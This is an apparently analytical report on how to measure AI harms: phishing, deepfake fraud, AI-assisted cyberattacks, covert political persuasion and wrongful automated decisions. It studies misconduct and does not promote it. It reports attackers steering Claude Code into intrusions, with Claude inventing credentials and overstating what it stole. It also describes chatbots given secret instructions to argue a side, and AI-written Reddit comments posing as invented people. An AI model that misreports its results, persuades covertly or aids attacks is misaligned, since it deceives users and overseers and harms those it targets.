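*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* reports an experiment with 7,700 participants in which software looked up each person on the web and wrote them a personalised phishing email. People clicked on these almost three times as often as on generic phishing emails, whether a human or an AI had written the generic ones. This suggests that the extra harm from AI might come from personalisation, since AI authorship alone seems to have made little difference to clicks. Gathering personal details by hand for thousands of people used to be expensive, and AI makes it cheap. In a survey of fraudulent email,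 counting the personalised emails might therefore be a better guide to harm than counting those written by AI.

### Scams without a denominator

Mengesha and colleagues tried to determine whether deepfake investment scams in the United States were becoming more harmful relative to people's exposure to them, but concluded that the question was "unclassifiable".

A search of the AI Incident Database (AIID) found 13 matching entries for 2024 and 21 for 2025. The 2025 entries represented between 23 and 970,166 victims, a range too wide to be useful. An alternative estimate uses the FBI's investment fraud complaints, which rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and the finding that only about one fraud victim in twenty complains to an official body. For cryptocurrency schemes alone, this gives around 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025.

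Mengesha and colleagues offer these as possible numbers of deepfake victims but say they can't tell how many of the complaints involved a deepfake. If only the 4,400 investment complaints that mention AI involved one, the same multiplication gives 88,000 victims in 2025, about a fourteenth as many.

Exposure was even harder to estimate, because it should count every time a deepfake scam reached somebody, and nobody records the times people ignored one. Security companies publish large increases, such as a 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts at call centres between 2024 and 2025, but that figure doesn't measure attempts on American investors, and better detection would also raise it.

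Mengesha and colleagues lean towards thinking that exposure grew faster than harm, which they say would suggest that people are learning to spot these scams. I doubt that inference. If AI makes a scam almost free to send, fraudsters will also send it to people who were never likely to fall for it. The share of attempts that succeed would then drop even if nobody became more careful.

For voice-clone fraud, Mengesha and colleagues did reach a classification, but only by counting everyone who might receive such a call as exposed. They call this group "a rather weak denominator". Suppose, for example, that a country of 250 million people has 10,000 victims one year and 15,000 the next, while the number of fraudulent calls grows from one million to three million. The number of victims per person exposed would rise by 50%, even though the number per call fell by half.

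| Exposure counted as | Year one | Year two | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could be called | 40 victims per million | 60 victims per million | Up by half |
| Fraudulent calls | 1 victim per 100 calls | 1 victim per 200 calls | Down by half |

The population barely changes, so the number of victims per person follows the same trend as the number of victims. Dividing by the number of calls fraudsters make would show whether each call had become more likely to succeed, but that number isn't public.

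### The cyberattack reports of autumn 2026

Several official bodies and companies reported a surge in hacking in autumn 2026 and linked it to AI. They had measured quite different things.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the most direct claim, saying on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by AI agents running on software designed for security testing. The NCSC named the framework attracting the most attention, so its evidence seems to include the attackers' tools as well as the speed of the attacks. It added that the attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no new abilities.

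That is good evidence that AI-assisted attacks increased. But "marked" doesn't tell us the size of the increase, and attackers who switched to AI from older methods would raise the count of AI-assisted attacks without raising the total. The NCSC's other figures don't settle this. In April its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the agency was still handling about four nationally significant incidents a week (Tabahriti, 2026, for Reuters). Horne has also said that it managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May, and that around 75% appeared to involve states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. These figures predate the autumn and cover the severity of the attacks and who was behind them, not whether AI was involved.

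Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The daily rate was roughly eight times as high. The rise is well documented, but the evidence linking it to AI is weaker, because many of the breaches are only thought to involve AI. The number of reports can also exceed the number of attacks. If hackers break into one company that stores data for 300 others, all 300 may have to report a breach.

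On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek. The FBI explicitly attributed the campaigns to AI, but its statement is a warning to defenders and can't be used to calculate a rate.

The security firm VulnCheck counted software flaws instead of attacks. According to the French technology site Clubic, more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Much of the increase may be good news, since defenders also use AI to find and fix flaws. VulnCheck found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

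If the share held steady at 1.4% while the total grew from fewer than 50,000 flaws to 100,000, the number of exploited flaws rose from under 700 to 1,400. That number may rise further, because attackers have had little time to use the most recently found flaws.

This can be true despite seeming to conflict with what British officials said in early November. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that they warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents to come, but that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws. VulnCheck counts each exploited flaw once, whether attackers use it once or against ten thousand companies, so its count is a poor measure of the number of attacks. The NCSC's later announcement is also consistent with its earlier one, because attacks on old, familiar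 weaknesses can multiply even if attackers don't use newly discovered ones.

### Why the trend in bank breaches can't be classified

Mengesha and colleagues also asked whether AI-enabled attacks were causing more data breaches at financial firms with at least 1,000 employees. They compared the twelve months to October 2024 with the following twelve. Their data came from yearly studies by the telecoms company Verizon, which gathers cases from investigators, insurers and police.

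| Confirmed breaches in finance and insurance | To October 2024 | To October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large organisations | 117 | 50 |
| Organisations of unknown size | 648 | 892 |
| All organisations | 927 | 1,300 |

Breaches at large firms fell by more than half while breaches in the whole sector rose by 40%. The fall may not be real, because Verizon didn't know the size of the organisation in about 70% of the breaches in both periods. If only one in ten of the 892 such breaches in the later period was at a large firm, the fall would become a rise, unless the same was true of the earlier 648. Verizon's contributors also change from year to year.

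There was also no count of attacks to divide by. A bank has to disclose certain breaches, but it normally tells nobody about a failed attack. Among large organisations, 87% of recorded incidents in the first period and 96% in the second were breaches. Attackers almost certainly don't succeed that often, so most failed attacks must be missing from the records.

Verizon's data also don't show which breaches involved AI, so Mengesha and colleagues assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks on the sector now do, counting any use of AI by the attacker. They had some support for this in data Anthropic gave Verizon on 793 users who had broken Anthropic's rules. The typical user had asked for help with about 15 different hacking techniques. But all 793 had chosen to use an AI model, so the data don't show how many hackers use none. And if every attack counts as AI-enabled, the number of AI-enabled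 attacks is the same as the total number of attacks, so it can't show what AI has changed.

The two incident databases had too few matching entries to be much help. The AIID had one for the first period and two for the second, and the OECD's monitor had three and four. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that financial regulators may already have enough data to answer the question, since they receive breach reports directly.

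### An attack recorded in the logs

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had manipulated the company's programming tool, Claude Code, into attacking large financial institutions, technology companies and government agencies. Mengesha and colleagues describe it as the first documented large cyberattack carried out with little human intervention.

In this case, the attackers used Anthropic's own service, so the company could see what they asked for and what Claude did, rather than inferring AI use from a surge in breaches or the style of an email. Such records are close to the best possible evidence that AI took part. They are less direct evidence of who was responsible, because chat logs don't show which government, if any, the attackers worked for.

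Logs can also be an unreliable measure of how much damage an attack did. The accountancy body ICAEW notes that Claude sometimes made up usernames and passwords, and claimed to have extracted secret information that was public. Counting stolen secrets from Claude's progress reports would therefore have given too high a total. A reliable count of the harm would need confirmation from the organisations that the group attacked.

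Evidence from AI companies' logs may become rarer. The NCSC linked the attacks of autumn 2026 to illegally resold access to companies' models and to cheap open models. Hackers can run open models without leaving logs at any AI company.

### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware

In ransomware attacks, criminals lock an organisation's files or threaten to publish them, and demand money. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) stated that AI had driven 80% of such attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of its four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

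The figure comes from a list of 2,811 attacks, of which the paper links 2,272, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". The paper counted every attack by a group that supposedly used AI, whether or not AI had any role in that attack.

The eight rows in the paper's table of prominent groups add up to exactly 2,272, so the 80% figure depends entirely on eight yes-or-no judgements.

| Group | Attacks | Source cited beside the group's name |
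|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page warning of AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | US government advisory |
| BlackBasta | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's article |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's page on one attack |
| Funksec | 74 | Security company's research |

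According to *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025), none of the US advisories cited as evidence mentions AI. Removing the four groups in this table whose evidence depends on those advisories leaves 565 attacks, or 20% of the total. Judging by its title, the source for Akira is a prediction about the year after the data end. Removing Akira too lowers the share to 9%, which still includes every attack by the three remaining groups.

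Other passages should have made readers doubt the paper. It lists WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, but both spread in 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT, using ordinary self-copying code.

The claim became simpler as it spread. The paper's own summary had already described attacks by groups that use AI as attacks that AI "drives". The MIT group's *Newsletter #59* (2025) told members that AI now powered 80% of ransomware attacks. In September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025), an article on a trade site, said the statistic "isn't theoretical" and came from "comprehensive, real-world data".

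The criticism came about six months later. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", and another, Marcus Hutchins, mocked its methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. By October 31, MIT had taken the paper offline. It said a revised version was in preparation, Techzine reported.

Beaumont's own evidence, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, is that companies that respond to these attacks keep finding the classic causes, such as stolen passwords and devices that nobody has updated. This is a strong argument against AI having run most attacks from start to finish, but a weaker one for his conclusion that AI ransomware "is not a thing". A criminal who got in with a stolen password may still have used a chatbot to write code or draft the ransom note, and investigators would see only the password. His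 evidence also dates from a year before organisations began reporting attacks by AI agents to the NCSC, and those agents exploit the same weaknesses.

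## How much covert political persuasion uses AI, and does it work?

A hacker leaves stolen files or a locked server behind, but a voter whom hidden propaganda has persuaded looks like any other voter. Nobody can count such voters directly. Researchers have to estimate how much propaganda there is, how many people see it and how many of those people change their minds, and then multiply:

people persuaded = items produced × people reached per item × share of them persuaded

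Most news stories report the number of items produced, which is easy to count but a poor measure of harm. A million AI-written posts from a foreign agency's fake accounts could do less harm than one campaign worker's fake video of a candidate, if almost nobody reads the posts and the video spreads.

| | Items | People reached | Share persuaded | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of fake accounts | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 100 |
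| One fake video | 1 | 4,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 2,000 |

The network persuaded 100 people, a twentieth as many, despite producing a million times as much material. Even persuading those 100 may not count as harm done by AI if the agency would otherwise have paid people to write the posts.

"Covert" can also mean different things. A foreign influence operation hides who is behind it. A political advertisement in the United States usually names its sponsor but may not disclose that its images were made with AI. A chatbot that quietly argues for a policy hides that it is trying to persuade. We can learn little about one of these from evidence about the others.

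### Operations that companies have caught

In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that were trying to influence American debates about AI (*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, 2026). Such operators use chatbots for more than writing posts. People running accounts described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) invented personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to support an influencer critical of the United States. They also asked for code to automate logins on several social networks, and used ChatGPT to tidy lists of usernames for spreadsheets and polish reports on their own work.

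Other companies report similar findings. Google's threat analysts reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups accounted for about three-quarters of influence operations' use of its Gemini models, and that AI mostly helped operators work faster. Microsoft said it had identified more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content in July 2025, over twice as many as in July 2024. Microsoft's count could rise without any increase in the amount of content published, for example if an agency replaced its cartoonists with an image generator.

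Morgan Wack and colleagues at Clemson University came closer to measuring what AI adds by studying a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it began using AI to produce articles. AI increased the site's output, and people in a survey experiment found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The experiment can't show how many people read the articles on the site.

These operations were all caught, so they may not be typical. Careless operators are easier to catch, which would make influence operations look clumsier than they are. But an operation that reaches millions of people attracts journalists and investigators, so the record could instead exaggerate how large operations usually are. The record also misses operators who run open-weight models privately.

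A Chinese case from early 2026 shows how much OpenAI's knowledge of a covert campaign can depend on luck. Someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports about a much wider set of operations, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). From those reports, OpenAI concluded that the effort was large and sustained. If the user had edited them by hand, OpenAI would have seen only one refused request. A refusal alone doesn't stop a campaign, since operators can use another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which includes four cases of covert influence, notes that such activity is seldom confined to one platform.

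It isn't always clear what counts as one operation. OpenAI found that an account on X with a ChatGPT-made cartoon of President Trump had also posted images of the Philippine president that an earlier Chinese operation had shared. The company thought the overlap was suggestive but not enough to prove a connection. Counting the account as a separate operation, rather than as part of the earlier one, would raise the total by one.

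### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The most systematic count of AI in the November 2026 US elections comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising. The project counts an ad if it carries an AI disclaimer, if the news media or the tracking firm AdImpact have reported that it uses AI, or if staff suspect AI and the team confirms it. AdImpact also supplies the spending estimates.

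| Count published | AI advertisements | Estimated spending | Share of spending from the Republican side |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | Lower than in September |
| September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 83% |
| October 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million | 88% |

The May figures are from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), the September figures are from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and the October figures are from EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026).

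These counts include more than deepfakes. An advertisement with an AI-drawn background counts the same as one in which a candidate appears to say something he never said. The group also seems to have widened its search. In May it described keeping a close watch for deepfakes, and by September it was watching for other AI visuals as well. This may explain some of the rise from 33 to 164, but spending also rose fourfold over one summer of campaigning, which is too large an increase to dismiss.

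The group says its count is too low, because it is often impossible to tell for certain whether an advertisement used AI, and no federal rule requires a disclaimer. In September, 69% of the advertisements it had found had no disclaimer. By October the figure had passed 70%, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. The true share of AI advertisements without a disclaimer is probably higher, because disclaimers are one of the ways the group identifies them.

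After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported a total from the journalism institute Poynter and described it as more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 cycle. That implies that campaigns spent less than about $62,000 on AI ads in the 2024 cycle, a figure so small that a few overlooked ads would change the ratio greatly. A more useful comparison is with other advertising. In May, the $19.7 million was about 1% of the nearly $2 billion that had gone into congressional and governors' races.

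The AI Incident Database doesn't offer a better count of political fakes. More than half of the political entries in Atherton's latest roundup came from one search of the Kosovo press, and the political category also includes chatbots that gave wrong answers about the news.

### How many people see it

Studies of the 2024 elections mostly found that AI fakes had not spread far. VICE reported that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, had found 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during that year's European elections, mainly among people who already agreed with its message. In the United States, a street magician made a robocall faking President Biden's voice in 20 minutes for $1. But the security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about pet-eating and hurricane relief. These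 findings are now dated, because AI tools were weaker then and campaigns had barely started to pay for AI advertisements.

The counts of advertisements and spending for 2026 don't show how many people watched the advertisements. About six months before the election, a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six advertisements that used AI-generated content to mock James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. The group did not answer questions from PolitiFact. Adrian Shelley of the campaign group Public Citizen expected AI to play a bigger role than in 2024, but said its impact "remains to be seen".

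*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) describes Talarico as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. He won, and Republicans, who bought most of the AI advertisements, suffered heavy losses. These results don't show whether the advertisements worked, because Republicans might have lost by more or by less without them.

Paid advertisements are the easiest to measure, because Meta publishes figures for them. For ordinary posts, the platforms know much more than they share, including how many of the accounts that saw a post belong to real people. X ended free access to its data in 2023, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to track how posts spread. Outsiders can still count likes and shares, but some of those may come from an operation's own fake accounts. Activity on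 encrypted messaging apps such as WhatsApp, which campaigns in India and Brazil use heavily, is even harder to measure.

Chatbots' political reach is limited in a different way, because people seldom ask them about politics. Anthropic examined 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterms. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation.

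### What one open conversation can do

When people do talk to an AI system about politics, it can be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The comparison group chatted with an AI system about a topic unrelated to politics.

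The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary people. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, picked the policies they thought they could argue best, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even after 43 of them came back and trained against the AI that had beaten them, they were still less persuasive.

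The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short replies at human speed, it only tied with the trained debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making inaccurate claims. This is probably the study's most worrying result, because it means a persuader loses little by making things up.

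A separate experiment measured people's actions as well as their opinions. Participants talked to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

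Most of the effect on opinion wore off. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on a new decision to donate had also disappeared after four and a half months. A conversation the night before an election could matter more than these figures suggest, and one in the spring could matter much less.

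These participants had agreed to paid conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) has the same limit. In its two survey experiments with 19,145 people, chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. An advertisement can reach someone who has no interest in politics, but a chatbot conversation continues only if that person keeps typing.

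### Eight weeks of hidden argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to a political conversation. A precedent came in May 2025, when Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. A company could do the same more subtly to influence its users.

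The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and most of the other features people expect from ChatGPT, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

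The researchers measured opinion in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The results were very different.

| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
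| 95% interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The hidden argument probably had a small effect, but the single percentage point could be nothing at all, or nearly four.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. Velez and colleagues chose the topic because it relates to many everyday subjects, but after five weeks only a third of the group had seen an argument about it. They then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even so, basic income came up in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of its members never encountered it.

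But reach explains less of the gap than one might expect. Being in the hidden-argument group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Among those who heard it only because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations. Multiplying the two gives back the overall result:

0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.035

An open conversation was about ten times as effective as a hidden argument. About a factor of two comes from the hidden argument never reaching some people, and the other factor of five from its weaker effect on those it did reach. A typical hidden argument was 54 words long, in a conversation about something else, while the open one was 212. Repetition didn't help. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings heard more than twice as many hidden arguments as those whose chats had offered the fewest,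 but their opinions moved no further.

The two experiments are therefore consistent. AI is very persuasive once someone is discussing an issue with it, but a chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't easily start that discussion. The danger is greatest where the conversation is already about the issue, as in a fundraiser's text messages, an online debate, or a chat with the rare user who asks how to vote. Tests that measure only how persuasive a new model is will miss this difference, because they assume the discussion is already happening.

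Velez and colleagues also argue, on weaker evidence, that a company that persuaded people covertly would lose users. People in the hidden-argument group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. But they trusted it as much as the others did and used it about as much. The researchers were paying everyone to hold ten conversations a week, so use could hardly have fallen far. A company's real customers might leave sooner or never notice.

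A more determined effort might work better than the one in the experiment, because the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them more wary. But few people have fixed views on basic income, so the researchers expect hidden arguments about a heated election to have even less effect.

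### The experiment on Reddit

The strongest evidence that covert AI persuasion can go unnoticed comes from a study that many people think should never have taken place. For about four months up to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers did not tell the users or the moderators. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and some were tailored to guesses about the other user's age, sex and politics.

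The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them, and made it public in April 2025. In a draft paper, the researchers wrote that users had never suggested that AI was writing the comments. A user may have suspected it without saying so, but nobody exposed the accounts, even though the forum's members enjoy finding faults in arguments. A foreign agency would not have disclosed its role afterwards, and its comments would probably not appear in any count of influence operations.

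The draft also reported that the AI's comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. This result deserves much less confidence, because the researchers decided not to publish after the outcry and the analysis never went through proper review. The forum is also close to a best case for a persuader, because its members arrive wanting a debate and mark the comments that changed their view. They also raised the subjects themselves, whereas the hidden chatbot in the American experiment struggled to get anyone to discuss its subject.

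### Is the fear of AI misinformation overblown?

Simon and Altay, along with Schneier and Sanders, were right that AI did not decide the 2024 elections, and the American experiment supports their wider scepticism. People avoid politics, forget arguments and mostly see material they already agree with, and AI does not change that. Making propaganda a hundred times cheaper may only produce more material that nobody reads.

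A small average effect can still decide a close race. If 300,000 of a state's million voters use the same chatbot, and its owner moves 1% of them from one candidate to the other, 3,000 people change sides and the gap shifts by 6,000 votes. Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter. But this example probably overstates the risk, because their one-point estimate comes from a little-discussed policy, the true effect could be zero, and voters have much firmer views about candidates.

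Changed votes are only part of the harm. A fake video of a politician taking a bribe damages her reputation even if she wins by a landslide, and an average across thousands of voters can't show that harm. A fake can also do damage without changing anyone's mind. According to PolitiFact, the researcher Kaylyn Schiff and a colleague studied political deepfakes in 2024 and concluded that they had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties. People who already disliked a candidate had a new reason to, but a survey of voting intentions would show no change.

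The hardest harm to measure is the loss of trust in real evidence. During the war with Iran in March 2026, Grok reportedly labeled a genuine video proving the Israeli prime minister was alive as a deepfake. That same month, Grok and Gemini reportedly misidentified a real photograph of a graveyard, taken after a strike on an Iranian school, as one of a different disaster. Atherton lists both cases, but a count of political deepfakes would omit them because neither involved a fake. Researchers could detect this harm by showing survey participants a mix of genuine and fake clips every year. If people became better at rejecting the fakes but also stopped believing the genuine clips, deepfakes would have caused harm that experiments on attitudes to a single policy could not detect.

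## How many people have been wronged by automated decisions?

Governments and companies use software to help decide who gets benefits, who is arrested, who gets a job interview and who can borrow money. The people affected usually see only the decision, so few of them can report that software played a part. Courts and official inquiries have established that two government schemes, one in the Netherlands and one in Australia, wronged hundreds of thousands of people. Lawyers and reporters have found about two dozen wrongful arrests in the United States that followed the use of facial recognition. Nobody has counted the people wronged by software used in hiring and lending.

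### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare allowance. For years the tax authority treated many of them as fraudsters and demanded back everything it had paid them, often tens of thousands of euros, over mistakes as small as a missing signature.

The number of known victims grew as more people looked for them. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families who had used the same childminding agency and lost their allowance in 2014. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, and by then officials estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected. The government resigned a month later. Nearly 70,000 parents applied for compensation, and by 2025 caseworkers had recognised around 40,000 as victims. The count took about a decade, partly because caseworkers had to review the files one by one, and it still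 excludes anyone who never applied.

From 2013 the authority used a risk-scoring model that learned from past cases, so it was AI by most definitions. The model scored applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for checking. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the country's data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

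But the model only helped choose whom to check. Officials decided to reclaim the money, based on a harsh reading of the law. They found some families without the model's help, by investigating childminding agencies. The 40,000 are victims of the whole system, and the compensation figures don't show how many of them the model picked out.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was used to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as what they had earned every fortnight.

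Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings. The software divides her annual income of $26,000 evenly across the year, which gives $1,000 for every fortnight, including the thirteen when she was unemployed. It treats that $13,000 as unreported income and sends her a debt notice, which she has to disprove with old payslips.

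In November 2019 the government conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in June 2021, the judge said that about 433,000 people had unlawful debts totalling at least A$1.76 billion. About 381,000 of them had repaid around A$751 million. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in 2023 on how officials had let this happen.

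The Australian figure is more complete than the Dutch one because the government could search its own records for debts based on averaged income, without waiting for victims to apply. Some of the 433,000 people may have owed money, but averaging their income could not prove it.

Robodebt used plain automation rather than AI to divide by 26, so a strict count of AI harms would leave out one of the largest and best-documented harms that software has done to benefit claimants. The software also calculated correctly. Hoffmann uses the term "integration harm" for harm caused by how an organisation deploys a system, and she suspects that incident databases contain too few such cases because the press prefers more spectacular stories. Even when a database includes such a case, editors may count it as a single incident, so a scheme with 433,000 victims could add the same amount to the total as one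 fake video.

### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition

Police facial recognition compares a face, often from security footage, with a database of photographs and returns the closest matches. Most or all of those matches will be people who only look similar. The risk of misidentification is greatest when officers put the top match in a photo line-up, because the witness then sees one person whom software picked for resembling the suspect next to others who resemble the suspect less.

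The most detailed list of wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States is the American Civil Liberties Union's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, by Yu and Wessler, which names 14 people arrested between 2019 and 2025. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) gives a total of at least eight as of January 2025, based on a *Washington Post* investigation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026.

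Even the ACLU's list is incomplete. It omits these cases:

- Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the case).
- Jason Vernau, who spent three days in jail in Miami in 2024, according to the AI Incident Database.
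- A father in Jacksonville, Florida, whom Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, calls "Nick".
- Six people in New York City. The Legal Aid Society, which defends people who can't afford a lawyer, says it has seen seven such arrests in five years, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. Only one of the seven, Trevis Williams, is on the ACLU's list.

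Adding these nine gives 23. That total is less certain than the 14, because the only evidence for Legal Aid's other six cases is its own account, and Osorio's lawsuit has not reached a verdict.

Combining lists can also count someone twice. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* calls Robert Dillon the fifteenth victim, although he was already among the ACLU's 14. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* calls him Richard Dillon and dates his arrest to 2023, while the ACLU's list gives August 2024. A program that matched records by name and year would treat him as two people.

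The true number is almost certainly higher than 23, because police often don't have to tell the court or the suspect that they used facial recognition. The case of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother from Oklahoma, shows how its use can go unrecorded. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect in a series of Maryland frauds to an email list of police and private detectives. Somebody on the list ran it through facial recognition and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition, but told police in two others only that someone had "recognized" her.

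According to Yu and Wessler, the police then left facial recognition out of their applications for arrest warrants. Military police detained Williams in June 2021, and she spent six months in jail, although she had never been to Maryland. Her case became public only in 2026. If other cases take as long to emerge, the number of known arrests from 2024 and 2025 will keep rising for years.

People also get onto these lists by proving their innocence. Osorio could show he wasn't at the bank, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the man police wanted. Someone of the right height who was at home alone that evening would find it much harder to prove their innocence and might plead guilty to get a shorter sentence, which would make the software's match look correct.

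We can't turn the known arrests into a harm rate either. The New York Police Department's intelligence division ran about 26,000 facial recognition searches in 2025, a third of them without a supervisor's review, according to a report from the news site Patch cited in CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026). Dividing Legal Aid's seven cases by the number of searches would understate the risk, because most searches probably don't lead to an arrest and Legal Aid sees only its own clients. A useful rate would divide wrongful arrests by all arrests that followed a match, but a city watchdog found gaps in the department's record-keeping in November 2026.

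### How a paired test works

A job applicant or borrower rejected by a biased tool can't compare the decision with those other people received. Researchers can make that comparison with a paired test, which doesn't rely on victims to notice or report anything. They submit two applications that are identical except for one trait, usually a name that suggests the applicant's race or sex, and repeat this many times. If one group consistently does better, the trait must be the reason.

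Suppose researchers give a hiring tool 1,000 pairs of applications. In each pair, one applicant has a name common among white Americans and the other has a name common among Black Americans.

| | Black applicant accepted | Black applicant rejected |
|---|---|---|
| White applicant accepted | 200 | 55 |
| White applicant rejected | 40 | 705 |

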